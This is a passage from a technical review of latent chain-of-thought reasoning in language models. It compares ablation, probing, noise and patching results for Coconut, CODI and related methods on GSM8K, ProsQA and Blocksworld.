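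For Carmen's question, the search starts from 70 and finds 30 and 40 in the second and fifth vectors. It then finds 10 and 3 in the first vector and 5 and 8 in the fourth, so it recovers the whole trace.

This search found the standard trace for 54% of the questions that Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly. Allowing any of the listed alternative traces raised the figure to 65%, and also accepting operands from the question raised it to 93%. Under this loosest rule, the figures for Coconut with the smaller Llama and for CODI with either base model were 65% to 71%. They fell to between 8% and 17% when operands from the question were not accepted. These three models mostly store intermediate results, which is a sensible way to compress a trace because the model can still read the original numbers from the question.

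The loosest rule is easy to satisfy on short problems. A correctly answered one-step problem always passes, because its operands are in the question, and a two-step problem needs only one intermediate number somewhere in the lists. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five traces of the same length from other problems, and found at least one of them in only 2% to 8% of cases. But most of those traces end in a different answer, which probably makes them easy to rule out. A stricter control would keep the correct answer and change the numbers leading to it.

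Ouali and colleagues used a stricter criterion, which required all the intermediate results to appear in order as top-ranked tokens. They also included questions that the model got wrong. CODI met this criterion on 38.5% of questions and Coconut on 19.1%.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method doesn't require the trace in advance. It takes the top-ranked whole number in each vector as the result of a step, searches for a calculation that would produce it, and changes one of the numbers in the question. If Carmen solved 6 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 in the second vector should become 60. They made three such changes for each step. For Coconut with GPT-2, they could verify a full trace for 93% of correct answers if at least one of the three changes had to give the expected result, and for 67% if all three did. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a missing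 trace is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

This is better evidence than finding the numbers alone, because it shows that the vectors change with the question as the calculation requires, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the vectors. When Ouali and colleagues replaced CODI's latent steps with the steps from a copy of the question with one number changed, the answer matched the altered question only 32% of the time, compared with 97% for explicit CoT.

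The vectors may also hold more than the intermediate results. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only the results that they could decode from CODI's vectors, such as "20, 7, 27", before answering. This model scored 34.0%, or 35.7% when it also wrote the operators, while CODI scored 43.7%. In LOTUS, Fan and colleagues found that numbers from valid solutions other than the standard trace ranked among the top five tokens at some latent position 64% of the time. Both results fit a looser version of the compression view, in which the vectors encode a solution without copying the text of one trace.

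### Near-parity and its limits

LOTUS shows that a 3-billion-parameter model can skip written steps at test time on GSM8K with almost no loss of accuracy, but not that the model goes through the same steps in another form. Two models that each score 68% may solve different questions. If latent reasoning were compressed chain-of-thought, the latent model and the written chain-of-thought model should mostly fail on the same problems and often give the same wrong answers. Researchers could check this by comparing the models' individual answers.

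GSM8K traces are also short. About 99% of solutions have at most six steps, which is why Fan and colleagues chose six blocks. For longer solutions, LOTUS writes the remaining steps as text, so its near-parity provides little evidence about how well long reasoning can be compressed.

These scores are also not evidence of an ability that written reasoning lacks. Most of these methods train their latent steps to match a written trace or the hidden states it produces, so a successful method should score roughly the same as explicit CoT. In the GSM8K table, only SIM-CoT and LOTUS beat explicit CoT, by 2.1 and 1.4 points. Both results are with GPT-2, whose explicit CoT score varies by 1.4 points between papers.

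Written reasoning can also do much better than the written baseline, which produces one short solution and doesn't check it. With the 512 attempts that Kim and colleagues allowed, GPT-2 can solve most of the problems on which a single attempt fails. To show that latent steps add an ability, a latent model would have to solve problems that the same base model can't solve in writing, even with more text and attempts.

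## The view that training, not latent steps, raises the scores

The search and compression views both assume that latent steps help at test time, while a more sceptical view is that they do very little. Latent models learn from written traces, and this training may teach them to work out the answer in their ordinary layers as they read the question. If so, a model trained the same way without latent steps should score about as high, and switching off a trained model's latent steps should barely change its answers. Both predictions hold on ProsQA for the usual fine-tuned models, but the results on GSM8K are mixed.

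### Coconut's ablations

Hao and colleagues trained several stripped-down versions of Coconut with GPT-2. Here they are next to the baselines:

| | Traces in training | Before the answer | ProsQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | no | nothing | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Pause tokens | no | blank tokens | 75.9 | 16.4 |
| Coconut without its curriculum | no | latent steps | 76.1 | 14.4 |
| Coconut's curriculum without latent steps | yes | nothing | 95.5 | 21.6 |
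| Coconut's curriculum with pause tokens | yes | blank tokens | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| iCoT | yes | nothing | 98.2 | 30.0 |
| Coconut | yes | latent steps | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Explicit CoT | yes | written steps | 77.5 | 42.9 |

On ProsQA, the curriculum accounts for nearly all of Coconut's gain. Adding it to no-CoT raises accuracy by 18.8 points. Blank tokens before the answer add another 1.1 points, and replacing them with hidden states adds 0.4, but both differences are about the size of the variation between training runs. iCoT, which has no latent steps, scores 1.2 points above Coconut.

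On GSM8K, the same comparisons give 5.1 points for the curriculum, 2.5 for the blank tokens and 10.0 for the hidden states, so more than half of the gain comes from passing hidden states on. That share depends on the schedule, though. iCoT deletes the trace one token at a time instead of one step at a time, and it scores 8.4 points more than Coconut's curriculum without latent steps. Measured against iCoT, Coconut's advantage is only 4.1 points. (Hao and colleagues took the iCoT score from Deng and colleagues' paper, so other training details may differ too.)

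Without the curriculum, GPT-2 does no better with latent steps than when it answers immediately (no-CoT). On ProntoQA it does much worse, scoring 52.4% compared with 93.8% for no-CoT. This shows that GPT-2 doesn't learn to use latent steps from questions and answers alone, though they may still be useful after better training.

Hao and colleagues noticed that the versions without latent steps did well on the two logic tests, and concluded that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck there. This weakens their claim that Coconut solves ProsQA by searching in its latent steps. If GPT-2 can answer 95.5% of the questions correctly without those steps, Coconut's 97.0% is not evidence of such a search.

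Explicit CoT scores only 77.5% after training on the same traces, possibly because the model must choose the first link as soon as it starts writing a proof. The curriculum removes that choice early in training and makes the model predict the later steps, and eventually the answer, directly from the question. None of the ablations tests this explanation.

### One model with three ways of answering

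The no-CoT baseline trains without reasoning traces, and in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 runs it also trained for fewer epochs (25, compared with 50 for Coconut and generally 40 for CODI). Dilgren and Wiegreffe remove both differences by training single models to answer in three modes: immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning. Markers after the question select the mode, and the training loss adds up the errors in all three. CODI also keeps its usual loss for matching the teacher. The table shows each model's accuracy in each mode.

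| Accuracy (%) | ProsQA, at once | ProsQA, written | ProsQA, latent | GSM8K, at once | GSM8K, written | GSM8K, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2 | 88.2 | 94.2 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 22.1 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 29.2 | 59.4 | 30.1 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 37.2 | 33.7 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.8 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 36.1 | 53.6 | 33.7 |

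On ProsQA, the latent mode always scores within 0.4 points of answering immediately, a difference of at most two questions out of 500. Writing out the steps lowers GPT-2's score by about 6 to 7 points and Llama's by between 1 and 2.

Shared training also shrinks Coconut's lead over written reasoning. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained separate GPT-2 models, Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA and explicit CoT scored 74.2%, a gap of 23.8 points. In the shared model the gap is 6.0 points, and answering immediately beats explicit CoT by the same amount. Most of the original gap therefore came from differences in training. The rest arose because writing out the reasoning lowers accuracy, which the model can avoid without latent steps by answering immediately.

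With GPT-2, however, training on traces isn't enough to produce these gains. The three-mode CODI model also trained on traces, but it scores only 79.8% when it answers immediately, not far above the 76.0% of a separate no-CoT model. The three-mode Coconut model scores 94.2%. Gradually replacing the written steps therefore seems to matter more for GPT-2 than exposure to them. Llama does well with either method.

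On GSM8K, latent steps raise the score over answering immediately by 5.9 points for CODI with GPT-2 and 0.9 for Coconut with Llama. They lower the score by 0.3 points for Coconut with GPT-2 and 2.4 for CODI with Llama. Gains over separately trained no-CoT models ranged from 5.6 to 25.9 points.

These results probably understate what latent steps can do, because training on three modes together hurts the latent mode most. Coconut with GPT-2 scores 33.1% when trained for latent reasoning alone but 22.1% in the shared model, and CODI with Llama falls from 56.0% to 33.7%. The written mode loses at most 5.8 points. The control shows that a latent mode sometimes does no better than answering immediately, but it does not show that this is true of the stronger latent models in the published comparisons.

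An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result for one of these combinations. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) introduced the three-mode design and applied it to CODI with the same 1-billion-parameter Llama, trained on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA together. They also tested the model on SVAMP and on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

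| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 36.7 | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| Written steps | 42.1 | 80.4 | 48.5 |
| Latent steps | 41.6 | 83.3 | 48.5 |

Latent steps add 4.9 points on GSM8K, while Shen and colleagues found a 24.7-point gap between separately trained CODI and no-CoT models. The gain is much larger on MultiArith, at 15.6 points, and smaller on SVAMP, where most problems need only one step.

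The two experiments give similar scores when the model answers immediately (36.7% and 36.1%). The scores differ more in the latent mode (41.6% and 33.7%) and most in the written mode (42.1% and 53.6%). The latent gain therefore depends on how well each mode trains alongside the others, which the training data mix and loss weights can affect.

Both experiments are also limited because the mode that answers at once shares its parameters with the latent mode, so learning to use latent steps might have improved it too. The comparison therefore isolates the value of running latent steps at test time, not of including them in training. For ProsQA, Coconut addresses the question of training with a model that followed its curriculum without latent steps and still scored 95.5%.

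### Switching off latent steps in a trained model

Researchers have also tested trained models by stopping, removing or overwriting their latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five steps instead of six. They then measured the share of its steps each model needed to first reach the answer it gave in a full run. For comparison, they cut whole written steps from explicit CoT.

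| Share of steps needed (%) | Explicit CoT | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| ProsQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 | 98.1 | 54.4 | 44.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B | 89.3 | 19.5 | 30.9 |

On ProsQA, Coconut with GPT-2 gives its final answer before the first latent step. On GSM8K, it needs about half of its latent steps on average.

Latent steps could affect a model without changing its answer, for example by raising its confidence. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tracked the probability of the final answer, and on ProsQA it stays close to 1 however many latent steps the model runs. They also replaced each latent vector with the average vector for that position across the validation questions, which keeps the vectors in their normal range but removes anything specific to the question. This changed accuracy on ProsQA by at most 0.2 points.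 On GSM8K with GPT-2, accuracy fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI. With Llama, it fell by 5.8 points for Coconut and 25.0 for CODI.

Subtracting these losses from the Llama models' normal scores suggests that, without the information, Coconut would score about 30% and CODI about 31%, almost exactly the no-CoT score of 30.1%. The GPT-2 versions would score well below no-CoT, at about 7% and 11%.

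When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the latent steps from a Coconut version of GPT-2, its accuracy on ProsQA fell from 99.0% to 96.6%. They summarise the change as at most 1.0% across all the model families they fine-tuned. The 2.4-point drop for GPT-2 exceeds that maximum, but both figures are small compared with Coconut's 20-point lead over no-CoT.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tracked which concepts the model gave the highest probability at each step. When GPT-2 writes out a five-step proof, the next concept in the proof has the highest probability in the early steps, and the answer overtakes it only at the end. In Coconut, the answer has the highest probability from the start. They infer that the model computes the answer in a single pass and then copies it through the latent steps.

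This suggests another explanation for the probabilities that Hao and colleagues took as evidence of parallel search. They didn't report which concept had the highest probability, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that it is the model's final answer. That concept's lead over the others would grow in the same way if the model had already settled on an answer.

Aswal and colleagues removed latent steps on both benchmarks. The models they tested included one trained on Coconut's curriculum with pause tokens and a version of Coconut trained 30% of the time on examples from other stages of the curriculum.

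| Accuracy (%), with steps / steps removed | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 35.7 / 7.7 | 33.2 / 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 41.8 / 25.6 | 44.6 / 23.5 |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 95.4 / 95.6 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 26.4 / 21.4 | 26.8 / 3.9 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 / 91.8 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 | 51.7 / 49.4 |

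The ProsQA results agree with the other experiments, except for a 4.2-point loss for the mixed-stage GPT-2. The GSM8K results are harder to interpret, because a large drop shows that a trained model relies on its latent steps, but the model might have scored just as well if it had been trained without them.

The pause-token model is trained with blank tokens, which are the same for every question and so carry no information about the one it is solving. With Llama, removing them still cuts GSM8K accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%, because the model had learned to answer after a certain number of extra positions. Similarly, Coconut with GPT-2 loses 28.0 points when Aswal and colleagues remove its latent steps, but it was only 12.5 points ahead of a model that Hao and colleagues trained on the same curriculum without latent steps.

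The mixed-stage model, by contrast, scores 8.3 points higher on GSM8K with GPT-2 when its latent steps are removed. Its resulting score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues measured for explicit CoT. The model kept seeing examples from other stages during training, probably including fully written solutions, so it may write out its reasoning when it has no latent steps. If so, removing those steps switched the model to another way of reasoning instead of stopping it from reasoning.

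### What large amounts of noise can show

Cui and colleagues added random noise to the latent embedding after each model finished its latent reasoning and before it answered. The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in each dimension. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the noise vector has a typical length of about 2,770, while the latent vectors have an average length of 24, so the noise is large enough to destroy any useful information in the embedding.

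| Accuracy (%), clean / noisy | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.8 / 89.0 | 99.4 / 99.4 | 34.1 / 3.8 | 37.0 / 20.6 |
| CODI | 80.8 / 80.8 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 43.6 / 8.9 | 55.6 / 27.5 |
| SIM-CoT | 80.6 / 75.6 | 100.0 / 97.6 | 42.2 / 7.1 | 56.0 / 10.1 |
| CoLaR | 77.5 / 46.8 | 98.2 / 60.9 | 18.4 / 2.8 | 25.2 / 3.3 |
| Explicit CoT | 81.0 / 0.0 | 90.6 / 0.4 | 43.6 / 0.1 | 61.7 / 0.0 |

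In Cui and colleagues' comparison, most of the latent models keep their ProsQA accuracy, while the accuracy of explicit CoT falls to almost zero. They conclude that the latent models use shortcuts and that explicit CoT depends on its reasoning.

The explicit CoT result doesn't support the second half of that conclusion. A model that could no longer reason but still named one of the two options at random would score about 50%. A score of 0.0% to 0.4% suggests that the model wrote neither option in a usable form. Cui and colleagues also corrupted only the embedding of the last token before the answer, so nearly all of the written proof was still in the input. The noise probably broke the model's ability to produce text.

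The same applies to the GSM8K drops. Guessing already scores near zero there, so accuracy can't distinguish lost information from broken output. Replacing the vectors with their averages is a gentler test, and it leaves Coconut with Llama at about 30% instead of 20.6%, so some of the damage seems to come from the size of the noise.

The results are more convincing where the noise barely changes accuracy, because an intervention this crude can easily make a model look more dependent on its latent steps than it is, but can hardly make it look less dependent. If Coconut with Llama still answers 99.4% of ProsQA questions correctly after the noise has wiped out the vector it reads from, its answers can't depend on what that vector contained.

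Cui and colleagues also looked at which tokens the model attends to most when it answers. In one ProsQA example, the top ten are all in the question, while in one GSM8K example, most are latent steps. This fits the other evidence, but attention doesn't reliably show what a model uses. Aswal and colleagues found that the pause-token GPT-2 attends to its blank tokens on ProsQA but loses no accuracy without them.

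### Influence without necessity

Aswal and colleagues object that a model may use latent steps it doesn't need. A network can have several ways of reaching the same answer. If one is removed, the network may use another, so accuracy can stay the same even if the latent steps contribute when they are present.

They tested for this by running a model on one question and then on a second question with a different answer. In the second run, they replaced selected hidden states with those from the first and measured how far the output moved back towards the first answer:

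recovery = 1 − (difference from the first output after the replacement) / (difference before it)

A value of 1 means that the replacement fully restores the first output, and 0 means that it has no effect. (The difference is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.)

On ProsQA with GPT-2, replacing the question's hidden states restores most of the original output, but replacing the latent steps restores none of it. The latent steps have no measurable effect here, even when they are present and everything else favours the other answer, and this resolves much of the objection. On GSM8K, replacing all the latent steps at once gives the strongest recovery for Coconut and CODI. With Llama, recovery remains high for CODI but is almost zero for Coconut.

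Aswal and colleagues then looked for weaker effects. They found the directions in each latent vector to which the loss is most sensitive, and either deleted or amplified the vector's component in those directions. On ProsQA with GPT-2, deleting that component left accuracy intact. Amplifying it strongly, by up to 100 times, changed many of Coconut's answers, far more than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the influence of latent steps is a matter of degree.

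That is a fair correction to the word "bypassed", but it does little to support the claim that latent steps raise ProsQA scores. The effect vanishes at normal strength, so it can't explain a 20-point gain. It appears only at strengths the model never produces by itself, and Aswal and colleagues warn that such interventions can push a model outside its normal range.

Their pause-token control also bears on the view that Coconut performs a breadth-first search. They measured how much probability a model assigns to concepts one link from the person, then two links, and so on. In Coconut, the probability of the correct branch rises with each latent step while uncertainty falls, as expected from breadth-first search. The pause-token model shows the same pattern, although it passes no hidden states on. The mixed-stage GPT-2 passes them on but shows the opposite pattern. The pattern therefore seems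 to come from the curriculum.

There is good evidence that latent steps do carry part of the calculation in arithmetic. Cywinski and colleagues gave CODI three-step problems built from templates and found the two intermediate results in the third and fifth latent vectors. Accuracy was unchanged when they replaced either vector with an average from problems with the same intermediate value, but fell when the average came from problems with a different value. When they blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's activations over many versions of it, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally, so most of the remaining accuracy evidently requires the question itself.

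CODI doesn't carry out every calculation in its latent steps, even when each one depends on the last. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) trained CODI on sequences of calculations that have only one valid trace. The model stored the intermediate values for one or two steps but left out the middle ones in longer chains, and it did the last calculation only at the answer position.

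### Models that do need their latent steps

Latent steps matter much more in some models trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested such models on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with latent steps and 13.8% without, and a four-layer model scored 96.2% and 16.0%. The difference was smaller for an eight-layer model, which scored 80.7% with latent steps and 62.8% without, and a 12-layer model did no better with them (61.6%) than without them (63.0%). Unlike those of the fine-tuned GPT-2, the two-layer model's latent vectors gave most weight to the next correct concept and some to its neighbours.

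The lowest of these scores raise the same doubt as the noise results, because 13.8% is also far below chance on a two-option test. Training may explain them, since at each stage the model learns to name the concept i links along the path after i latent steps. With no latent steps, it may name a concept near the start of the path when the question asks about the end. That answer would be marked wrong even if the model had already computed the right one. The drop shows that the model can't produce the answer without latent steps, but leaves open how much of the problem it has solved before those steps.

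Width also affects the result. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models of about 15 million parameters with different shapes:

| Layers and vector length | With latent steps (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 layers, 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 layers, 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 layers, 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

The wide, shallow models do well but need their latent steps, while the narrow, deep ones do worse overall and hardly use them. No model with vectors of 64 numbers or fewer scored above 68.3%, and removing the latent steps lowered these models' scores by at most 2.9 points. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that depth alone doesn't produce shortcuts, but this is hard to reconcile with their full-width 12-layer model, which didn't need its latent steps.

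They attribute the contrast with fine-tuned models to pretraining. They fed equal mixtures of several token embeddings into Pythia-1B, a language model with publicly available checkpoints from throughout its training. In the final layers, the fully trained model's predictions concentrated on a few tokens, while those of a copy with random weights stayed spread out. This concentration increased gradually over pretraining. Learning to commit to one token may make it harder for a model to keep several paths open in its last hidden state, the vector that Coconut feeds back.

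This is plausible, but the models trained from scratch also have a tiny vocabulary, one symbol per concept and a different training target. Training a pretrained GPT-2 with the same target and the same simplified questions would show how much of the contrast comes from pretraining.

CoLaR (Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses stronger supervision, training each latent step to match the average embedding of a few consecutive tokens in the trace. Cui and colleagues used five tokens per step. When they cut the latent steps to zero, CoLaR's score fell to about 50% on ProsQA and almost zero on GSM8K. Under noise, its ProsQA scores were 46.8% and 60.9%. Unlike the explicit CoT scores, these are close to guessing, as expected if the model can still name an option but has lost the information it needs to choose.

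CoLaR needs its latent steps, but it clearly beats no-CoT in only one of four comparisons. With GPT-2, it scores 77.5% on ProsQA and 18.4% on GSM8K, about the same as no-CoT in Hao and colleagues' experiments. With Llama, it scores 25.2% on GSM8K, below the no-CoT score of 30.1% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured. The exception is ProsQA with Llama, where it beats no-CoT by about 10 points. CoLaR may depend on its latent steps mainly because it was never trained to answer without them.

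Strong supervision does not always produce this dependence either. Cui and colleagues also class SIM-CoT as strongly supervised, but it keeps 97.6% on ProsQA with Llama under the same noise. Their proposed trade-off, in which stronger supervision reduces shortcuts, fits CoLaR better than SIM-CoT.

They also tried to make Coconut itself depend on its latent steps. They mixed examples from earlier stages into later ones and, in the early stages, trained the model to predict only the next step, so that it saw the final answer less often. With both changes, GPT-2 scored 93.6% on ProsQA normally and 4.4% under noise. With only one change, its score under noise stayed above 93%. Together, the changes clearly altered how the model responds to noise, but 4.4% is again far below what guessing would score. Replacing the latent vectors with averages would better test whether the shortcut has gone.

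### What shortcut does ProsQA allow?

Researchers use "shortcut" for two different things here. A model might choose the right concept from a superficial cue without following any links, or it might follow the links properly inside its layers while it reads the question. Either would make the latent steps unnecessary, and none of the interventions above can distinguish between the two. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge the second possibility.

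Cui and colleagues favour the first. They suggest that ProsQA's simple, repetitive structure makes surface cues easy to exploit, but they don't identify a cue. Cheng and Zhang found one, which is that the correct concept tends to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. This cue works on the ProsQA question that Cui and colleagues use to illustrate attention, whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. Only one statement leads to gerpus ("Every terpus is a gerpus"), while two lead to boompus, one from storpus and one from Tom. A model that counted incoming links would answer correctly without finding the path from Eva through zumpus, jompus and terpus to gerpus.

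But a simple cue doesn't easily explain why the curriculum helps so much. The no-CoT model is trained on the same questions and answers, so it could also learn to count incoming links, yet with GPT-2 it reaches only about 76%, nearly 19 points less than with the curriculum. Perhaps the traces teach the model which links matter, and it then learns to follow several of them in one pass. GPT-2's 12 layers may be enough for this, since the average ProsQA proof has fewer than four links. Or the traces might just make the cues easier to find, though both explanations are still conjecture.

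A direct test would train GPT-2 on Coconut's curriculum without latent steps, using questions where the two concepts have equally long chains and equally many incoming links, and compare it with full Coconut. If the model without latent steps fell to about 50%, it had been relying on the cues. If it still scored above 90%, it must be following the links in its layers. In that case, a benchmark that needs latent steps would require proofs too long for a single pass.

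## Whether exact values and long plans defeat latent steps

GSM8K and Blocksworld both depend on exact intermediate results, and their reasoning traces use a small, fixed vocabulary. Yet Coconut with GPT-2 keeps about 62% of the gain from written reasoning on GSM8K and only about 2% on Blocksworld. It solved 37.9% of the 380 Blocksworld problems, four more than the no-CoT model. The best sentence-embedding model of Hwang and colleagues scored 80.8% on Blocksworld while passing its vectors directly to the next step, so latent steps can do much better on this test.

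Coconut may fail because small errors build up from one latent step to the next and nothing corrects them. It may also have had too few latent steps for plans that average nine moves, or its training may never have taught it the intermediate states. A shortage of training data is less likely to be the whole cause. Blocksworld has far fewer training problems than GSM8K, but CommonsenseQA has even fewer, and Coconut comes within two points of explicit CoT there.

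### How many latent steps Coconut had

Hwang and colleagues say their Coconut baseline replaces written steps with a fixed number of hidden states, but they don't give that number for Blocksworld. Their tables of training settings cover their own models and the two text baselines, but not Coconut.

Hao and colleagues' curriculum ends with six latent steps on both GSM8K and ProsQA. With six on Blocksworld, each latent step would have to cover one and a half moves of an average plan and two moves of the longest.

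Coconut's training schedule could do more damage than the number of latent steps. On GSM8K, the schedule replaces three written steps with latent ones, one stage at a time, and then deletes any remaining written steps. The final deletion removes only one step from a four-step arithmetic problem, but it would remove six moves at once from a nine-move plan, and no latent steps would have replaced those moves. A longer schedule is also risky, since Wei and colleagues found that Coconut's training sometimes collapsed when it replaced five written steps instead of three.

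The sentence-embedding models avoid this problem. They use one vector for each move and stop when the decoder's first token marks the answer. Hwang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to stop, and on Blocksworld it was right 98% of the time. Using one vector per move may also help the model answer the question, because the answer is the number of moves and the model could find it by counting its vectors. A model that always runs the same number of latent steps has to work out the count some other way.

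### How errors could multiply over nine moves

Longer plans also give errors more chances to occur. Suppose that each step has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others, and that the answer is right only if every step is. Accuracy over n steps is then pⁿ, and we can work backwards from the published scores to p:

| | Accuracy (%) | Steps | Implied accuracy per step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
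| GSM8K, explicit CoT | 43.4 | 4.3 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K, Coconut | 34.1 | 4.3 | 77.9 |
| Blocksworld, explicit CoT | 84.3 | 9 | 98.1 |
| Blocksworld, best sentence model | 80.8 | 9 | 97.7 |
| Blocksworld, Coconut | 37.9 | 9 | 89.8 |

By this estimate, a single step is harder on GSM8K, but a small weakness per step lowers accuracy more on Blocksworld. Coconut's per-step accuracy on GSM8K is about 5.5% lower, in relative terms, than explicit CoT's. The same relative loss on each of nine moves would reduce Blocksworld accuracy from 84.3% to about 51%. Plan length alone could therefore explain much, but not all, of Coconut's deficit on Blocksworld.

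The assumption of independent errors is crude, however. One wrong move changes which later moves are legal, so errors tend to cluster. A faulty plan with the right number of moves can also score as correct. Plans vary in length too, and the average of pⁿ over many lengths differs from p raised to the average length.

The biggest problem is that the no-CoT model scores 36.8% without any intermediate steps. Coconut may get its 37.9% the same way, by estimating the number of moves directly instead of carrying them out, in which case 89.8% doesn't measure how well it carries out a move.

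### Rounding to a word

Written reasoning can remove small errors when the model chooses a token. Suppose a model working on Carmen's puzzle question gives "30" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.6 as the result of 10×3. If it always picks the most likely token, it writes 30 in both cases, and the next step receives the same embedding. A latent model passes the vector itself to the next step, including any small deviation.

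Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, build a theory on this difference. They prove that noise too small to change which token ranks first can't change a written solution, which follows almost directly from the definition. The proof doesn't cover larger errors, which rounding can make worse. If the correct value is 30 but 36 narrowly outranks it, the model writes 36, and later steps receive the wrong number with no sign that 30 was nearly as likely.

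For latent steps, Zou and colleagues treat each vector as a function of the one before and add fresh random noise each time. Write L for the factor by which one step stretches the difference between two vectors, d for the length of the vectors and σ² for the variance of the noise. After M steps, the expected squared error is:

error = dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

The result depends heavily on L. In units of dσ², it comes to:

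| L | After 6 steps | After 9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 (limiting case) | 6 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 18.0 | 58.2 |

If each step shrinks differences, the error levels off, and a nine-move plan is hardly worse than a six-move one. If each step stretches them, the error more than triples between the sixth step and the ninth. The proof holds for any L, so it doesn't establish which case applies to a trained model. (Strictly, Zou and colleagues define L as an upper limit on the stretching, which makes the formula a worst case.)

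The theory also limits each step to the previous vector. Coconut can attend to the question and to every earlier latent step, so it may be able to recompute a value that has become blurred. It could also learn to remove noise from its vectors. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a latent model needs learned boundaries that keep its vectors close to valid ones. The graph-search construction by Zhu and colleagues removes noise by deleting small weights after every step.

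### Measurements of certainty

Zou and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2, trained with Coconut's curriculum and six latent steps. At each latent step they measured the probability of the top-ranked token, which they call the Symbolic Index. The index was between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K and below 0.6 on ProsQA, while it is close to 1 for written steps.

They link this index, I, to robustness through the top token's lead in raw score over the runner-up, which is at least log(I / (1 − I)). An index of 0.99 guarantees a lead of at least 4.6, while an index of 0.6 guarantees only 0.4. They conclude that a latent model's choices are easy to change.

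But this is only a minimum. If the top token has a probability of 0.3 and 700 others have 0.001 each, its lead is 5.7, more than an index of 0.99 guarantees. Below 0.5, where the GSM8K values lie, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A latent step also doesn't choose a token, so a reading spread over many tokens may just mean that the vector stores its value in a form the output layer isn't suited to read.

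Their noise test, which added random noise of increasing size to the hidden states, is better evidence. Explicit CoT's accuracy held up to a threshold and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's fell from the smallest amounts of noise onwards. Rounding to words should produce this contrast.

Coconut lost less accuracy on ProsQA than on GSM8K. Zou and colleagues argue that this is because exploration tolerates small deviations and calculation doesn't. A simpler explanation is that noise in the latent steps does little harm on ProsQA because Coconut with GPT-2 barely uses them there, as experiments that removed those steps found.

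They claim more broadly that certainty makes calculation reliable but prevents a model from exploring alternatives. This matches Coconut's high score on ProsQA and its lower one on GSM8K, but it doesn't clearly predict the result on Blocksworld. A Blocksworld solver needs to explore alternatives to choose among many legal moves, and it needs reliable calculation to track exact positions.

### Noise in sentence embeddings

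Hwang and colleagues ran a similar noise test with their anchored contextual model on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. They added random noise with a probability of 50% at one of three points:

- In latent-level inference, the noise went into the predicted vector, which then served as the next input.
- In one version of language-level inference, it went into the predicted vector before the decoder turned that vector into a sentence.
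- In the other, it went into the input vector that the encoder had made from the sentence.

Language-level inference held up better on both tests, and accuracy fell faster on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA. Hwang and colleagues conclude that putting steps into words limits the build-up of errors, and that exact numbers make noise more harmful.

The second conclusion needs some care because accuracy can fall further on GSM8K than on CommonsenseQA. Without noise, the model scores 38.3% on GSM8K and 35.5% on CommonsenseQA in latent-level inference. Guessing scores almost nothing on GSM8K but 20% on CommonsenseQA. Noise that destroyed all the information would therefore lower accuracy by about 38 points on GSM8K and about 16 on CommonsenseQA.

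They didn't repeat the test on Blocksworld, but their ordinary results there are more informative. The anchored model scored 76.3% with rounding, which turns each vector into a sentence and back, and 80.8% without it. The unanchored model scored 70.0% and 70.5%. Only the mixed variant, which hadn't trained on the kind of vector it received without rounding, scored much lower that way. If errors built up naturally, rounding should have helped most on Blocksworld, which has the longest traces.

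The lack of rounding alone therefore can't explain why Coconut fails on Blocksworld, because the model that scored 80.8% doesn't round either. Coconut might still make larger errors at each step, but that would be because of how it learned its vectors.

### Chains in which every value depends on the last

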